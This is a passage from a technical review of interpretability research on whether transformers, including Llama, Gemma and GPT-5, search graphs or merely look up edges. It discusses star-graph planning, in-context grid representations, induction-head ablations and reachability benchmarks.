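In a model that guesses the first node, the heads that follow edges still causally affect the output, so patching them would change most of the nodes the model writes. A researcher who studied the step from 3 to 5 could describe the circuit correctly but wrongly call it planning.

Averaging over a whole path can hide the problem even in causal scrubbing. Suppose a model really does search, and a researcher's hypothesis covers only edge-following. On the star with two arms and 20 nodes per path, a swap that destroyed the search but preserved edge-following would leave the model guessing between two arms at the first node. If a uniform guess covers 100 labels, its loss is ln 100, or about 4.61, and the average score over the 19 nodes is

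(0.036 − 4.61) / (0 − 4.61) = 0.99

The hypothesis scores almost perfectly even though it leaves out the search. On the first node alone it would still score 0.85, because choosing between two arms is much easier than choosing among 100 labels. The score falls to 0 only if the baseline is a random choice between the arms.

So tests of planning need to compare the model's choice at a node with several outgoing edges against a random choice among them. Xu and colleagues built this into their task by asking only for the first node. On the example star, a useful intervention would change the goal from 6 to 7 without changing the graph. A model that searches should then switch from 3 to 2 at node 1. Models that search and models that don't could both still output 5 at node 3, because a model that searched for the first node can follow edges for the rest.

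Huang and colleagues examined attention at this first choice in star graphs with five arms. After ordinary training, an eight-layer transformer got 97% of the training examples right but only 20% of new ones, no better than guessing. It attended mainly to the start node, in the last two layers. The same network trained with multi-token prediction reached 100% and attended mainly to the goal, in layers 3 and 4. This difference is consistent with a search that starts from the goal, but the evidence is correlational.

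In graphs with several branching points, the accuracy of random guessing is the product, over all steps, of the share of outgoing edges that still lead to the goal. With three steps and one right edge out of two at each, it is 1/8. In a dense graph, almost every edge may lead to the goal, so a model that ignores the goal will rarely choose a wrong edge.

Some of the evidence for search mechanisms in small models comes from cases where the model had to choose between edges. Brinkmann and colleagues measured the effect of replacing register tokens at nodes with two children, and the models of Saparov and colleagues had to choose the first step out of the start node. The main example in the circuit-tracing study by Dai and colleagues is the path 4→5→7. The model's prediction of node 5 can be evidence of planning only if node 4 also had an edge that did not lead to 7.

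## Evidence from pretrained language models

A transformer trained only on graph problems may develop mechanisms that other models never need. Llama, Gemma and GPT-5 learned mainly from ordinary text and are far too large for the full reconstruction that Saparov and colleagues carried out on six-layer models. Llama 3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads. Researchers have instead looked for particular signs in these models, such as vectors arranged like the graph or attention heads that look up edges.

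### Triangle detection in Llama

Dai and colleagues looked for ISF, the proposed layer-by-layer assembly of shapes, in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct. They described each graph in sentences, asked for the triangles, and fine-tuned the model for four rounds on 1,000 examples. It then got 58.86% of 200 test graphs right. (No whole number of graphs out of 200 gives that percentage, so it may be an average over several runs.)

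Dai and colleagues plotted the model's internal vectors with t-SNE, as they had for their small models. Graphs with the answers 302 and 304 separated more clearly at layer 23 than at layer 17. They also measured how well clusters of vectors matched the answers, using two standard scores, the adjusted Rand index and normalised mutual information. Both scores rose with depth, then dipped slightly in the last layers. They attribute the dip to explanations in the model's responses, 23% of which contained Python code, while others described how the nodes were connected.

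The correct triangle becomes easier to read from the vectors in later layers, but as with the small models, these clusters are weak evidence for ISF. The late separation of 302 and 304 fits a model that identifies the third node last, but it also fits one that only stores the edge list, because both triangles contain the edge 3→0. The researchers did not intervene on the vectors, so the test does not show what information the model uses.

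Much of the models' performance also came from fine-tuning. In a second test, on squares, Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct found a square in one of 283 graphs before fine-tuning and in 66% of them afterwards. Two smaller models, from the Llama and Qwen families, went from about 1% or less to 50% and 57%. But the test graphs had only four different answers, and the training graphs had the same four, so a model could do well by learning to choose among four labels, without being able to extract any other square.

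In a third test, Dai and colleagues asked three small language models to draw a "house". None could do it after fine-tuning on 200 sentences that defined the shape in words, but they succeeded in 50–85% of attempts when the training text also listed the connections between the nodes. The researchers conclude that the models do not form new concepts from what they already know. However, the one definition they print describes a cycle of four nodes with a fifth attached to one corner. That shape has five edges and a house has six, so a model that understood the definition would still have drawn the wrong graph.

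### Vectors that come to match a graph

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, studied models without any fine-tuning. They placed 16 unrelated words, such as "apple" and "bird", on a 4×4 grid and moved at random from neighbour to neighbour. Llama 3.1-8B read the resulting list of words and had to continue it. On the example graph, ignoring the direction of the edges, such a walk could read

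`4 2 1 3 5 3 1`

and the next node should be 2 or 3. The task has no goal and any neighbour counts as correct, so the model needs only one edge and never has to look ahead.

The researchers averaged each word's vectors over the last 50 tokens and plotted the averages along the two directions in which they varied most. After a long enough walk, the 16 points at layer 26 formed a recognisable grid. When the words were arranged in a ring instead, the points formed a ring. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6, as their meanings would suggest, but almost opposite each other by layer 26, matching their positions in the ring. When the ring used the days of the week in a scrambled order, the normal order still dominated the first two directions, and the new ring appeared in the third and fourth.

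Park and colleagues measured the match with the Dirichlet energy, which is twice the graph Laplacian's sum of squared differences between neighbouring words' average vectors. The energy is low when neighbours have similar vectors, as in small models that memorise a graph. It reached its minimum shortly before accuracy began to rise quickly. They concluded that the model first learns the structure and then uses it to make valid predictions.

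They also considered whether the model was merely copying neighbours it had already seen. A rule that always predicts correctly once a word has appeared once or twice did not reproduce the model's learning curve, which rose slowly at first and then quickly. This rules out perfect copying, but a circuit that copies unreliably at first could also produce a slow start.

### Copying edges or using the map

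Later work disagrees about whether this geometry causes the predictions. Arditi (2026), in *In-context learning of representations can be explained by induction circuits*, argues that the geometry is a by-product. The model could solve the task with induction heads and the previous-token heads they rely on, which copy information about each token to the next position. In a random walk, any word that followed the current word earlier is one of its neighbours, so repeating it is a valid step.

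Arditi tested this by setting the output of selected heads in Llama 3.1-8B to zero. Accuracy here is the total probability that the model gives to valid neighbours:

| Heads removed | Accuracy | Grid in the vectors |
|---|---|---|
| None | about 0.90 | clear |
| 32 random heads | about 0.85 | not reported |
| 4 strongest induction heads | about 0.60 | not reported |
| 32 strongest induction heads | about 0.40 | still there |
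| 2 strongest previous-token heads | below 0.60 | not reported |
| 32 strongest previous-token heads | about 0.30 | disrupted |

Without the 32 induction heads, the model kept the grid but lost more than half its accuracy, so the grid alone is not enough for good predictions.

Arditi also showed how copying could create the grid. If each node starts with a random vector *e* and receives the average of its neighbours' vectors, the plot changes from a shapeless cloud to a clear grid after one round. On the example graph without directions, and with starting vectors that are orthogonal and of length 1, the mixed vectors have these inner products with the mixed vector of node 6:

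| Node | 4 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to node 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

A model at node 1 that moved towards the greatest similarity would correctly choose node 3 over node 2. One round of copying between neighbours is therefore enough to produce what looks like a learned distance, even in a model that never uses it to find a path. Arditi acknowledges that this does not explain why the grid appears only late in the walk, even though previous-token heads are active from the start.

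Ransome (2026), in *In context learning representations, byproduct or mechanism?*, removed the geometry by finding three directions that captured most of the grid over ten runs and deleting them from the model's vectors. Accuracy fell from 89.4% to 69.5%, while deleting three random directions left it at 89.7%. Removing the 32 strongest previous-token heads instead reduced accuracy to 28%, and removing both the heads and the three grid directions reduced it to 20%, close to the 18.8% expected from guessing. Ransome concludes that the geometry is a significant part of how these heads help, but not all of it.

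The comparison with random directions is weak because three random directions out of 4,096 contain almost nothing. The deleted directions are also those in which the 16 words differ most. Deleting them makes the words harder to tell apart, which would damage simple copying too.

Kowalyshyn, Duggan and colleagues (2026), in *Belief or Circuitry?*, mixed walks from a grid and a ring that used the same words. With equal amounts of each, both shapes appeared in the model's vectors, in separate directions. They then copied the final position's vector from a run on one graph into a run on the other, with both walks ending at the same word. In late layers, the copied vector shifted the model's preference almost completely to the graph it came from, even for edges absent from the second prompt.

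That result could still reflect copying, because a late vector at the final position already contains most of the prediction, and the run that supplied it had probably seen those edges. Adding one average "grid minus ring" direction is a better test, because the direction contains no prediction for a particular prompt. This recovered 45% of the difference between the two graphs, while two control directions had almost no effect. But edges absent from the prompt were much harder to influence. On the ring, the study's normalised energy also rose from 0.785 to 0.828 as the walk grew, although a lower value is supposed to mean a better match. Kowalyshyn and colleagues conclude that copying and inference about the graph's structure operate together.

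The case for copying is the stronger of the two, and it connects these models to edge search. Previous-token heads perform the same step as edge binding, and induction heads then find the matching edge. Arditi's ablations are causal evidence that a model trained on ordinary text looks up edges in its prompt. They do not show that it chains several lookups within one pass, because the task never requires more than one lookup.

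*Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (Lepori, Linzen and colleagues, 2026) tests a task that does require more than one. After a random walk, four models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families saw examples of a rule, such as replacing each word with the word two squares below it, and had to apply the rule to a new word. The models had formed the expected geometry but mostly failed the task, with the best results on the 4×4 grid around 40%. Some models could infer the rule itself, since they exceeded 75% when the prompt gave each word's coordinates. The words' vectors also matched the grid less well in the examples than in the walk. Lepori and colleagues describe the geometry as "largely inert", meaning that models form it but rarely use it for anything else.

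### Reachability in a single pass

*Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* tests whether pretrained models can tell if one node reaches another. It covers GPT-5, GPT-5.4 mini, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, all with written reasoning switched off. Each prompt contained three solved examples and a random graph with 8 to 128 nodes and the same number of edges. A model passed if it scored at least 90% on the largest graphs after a correction for guessing, which means answering 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly. A task counted as solved if any of the five models passed.

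The researchers compared the results with seven theories of what transformers can do, six of which apply to these tasks:

| Task | Theories predicting success | Theories predicting failure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does this edge exist? | 4 | 2 | solved |
| One, two or three chained lookups in a list of letters | 5 | 1 | not solved |
| Is there a path, following edge directions? | 0 | 6 | not solved |
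| Is there a path, ignoring directions? | 0 | 6 | not solved |

All six theories were right about reachability, though some of their predictions rest on unproved conjectures. Across all 17 tasks, the best theory matched 12 results. But the models failed on 15 tasks, so predicting failure every time would have been more accurate than any of the theories.

A theory can also make a correct prediction for the wrong reason. The theories describe what happens as graphs grow without limit, but small transformers trained from scratch in the same study failed at reachability with only eight nodes. These models also failed to learn whether an edge exists until the researchers put the question first and labelled every edge during training, which suggests that the problem was in learning.

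The failure on a single lookup need not conflict with the evidence for induction heads. The list used only four different letters, and the model had to find the most recent earlier copy of the last one. In a long list, that meant attending to one copy among dozens, whereas in a random walk any earlier copy of the current node would lead to a valid neighbour.

Partial scores on reachability are hard to interpret because the random graphs allow a shortcut. When directions are ignored, about 14% of the nodes in a large graph of this kind have no edges, and roughly seven in ten of the "no" questions involve one of them. A model that answered "yes" whenever both nodes appeared in the edge list would be right about 85% of the time, or about 70% after the correction for guessing. It would still fail the test, but its score could be mistaken for evidence of a limited ability to search.

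### When the model can write out its search

GPT-5 did far better when it could reason in writing. With medium reasoning effort, it solved most of the tasks up to the largest size. The reported exceptions were bracket matching, binary addition and one task that combines several lookups, so it solved both kinds of reachability task. The theories cover only a single forward pass, so this result does not contradict them.

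A mechanism has to explain different things when a model writes out its reasoning. On the example graph, a model could write that 6 comes from 5, 5 comes from 3 and 3 comes from 1, and then answer 3. A circuit that finds one edge can explain each of these statements, but not why the model starts at the goal or, in a search from node 1, why it goes back after reaching the dead end at node 4.

The choice of token to examine also matters. If researchers patch the model as it writes its final answer, they may find only a head that copies the 3 from the reasoning above, because the search took place over the earlier tokens. Rameshkumar and colleagues found that DeepSeek R1's mistakes mostly began with an overlooked edge, which suggests that accurate lookup remains important even when the model can write down any number of steps.

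The written steps do not always explain the answer, though. Lepori and colleagues also gave their rule task to GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash. With reasoning, some of these models did fairly well when the words formed a line, but accuracy collapsed on grids. The two Gemini models were almost perfect when the prompt described the grid, so their difficulty was in recovering the grid from the walk. Without reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse, but Flash sometimes did much better. All four models date from 2025, and newer ones may well do better on grids. Researchers could test whether a model's answer depends on its written search by changing one edge in the reasoning and checking whether the later steps and the answer change with it.
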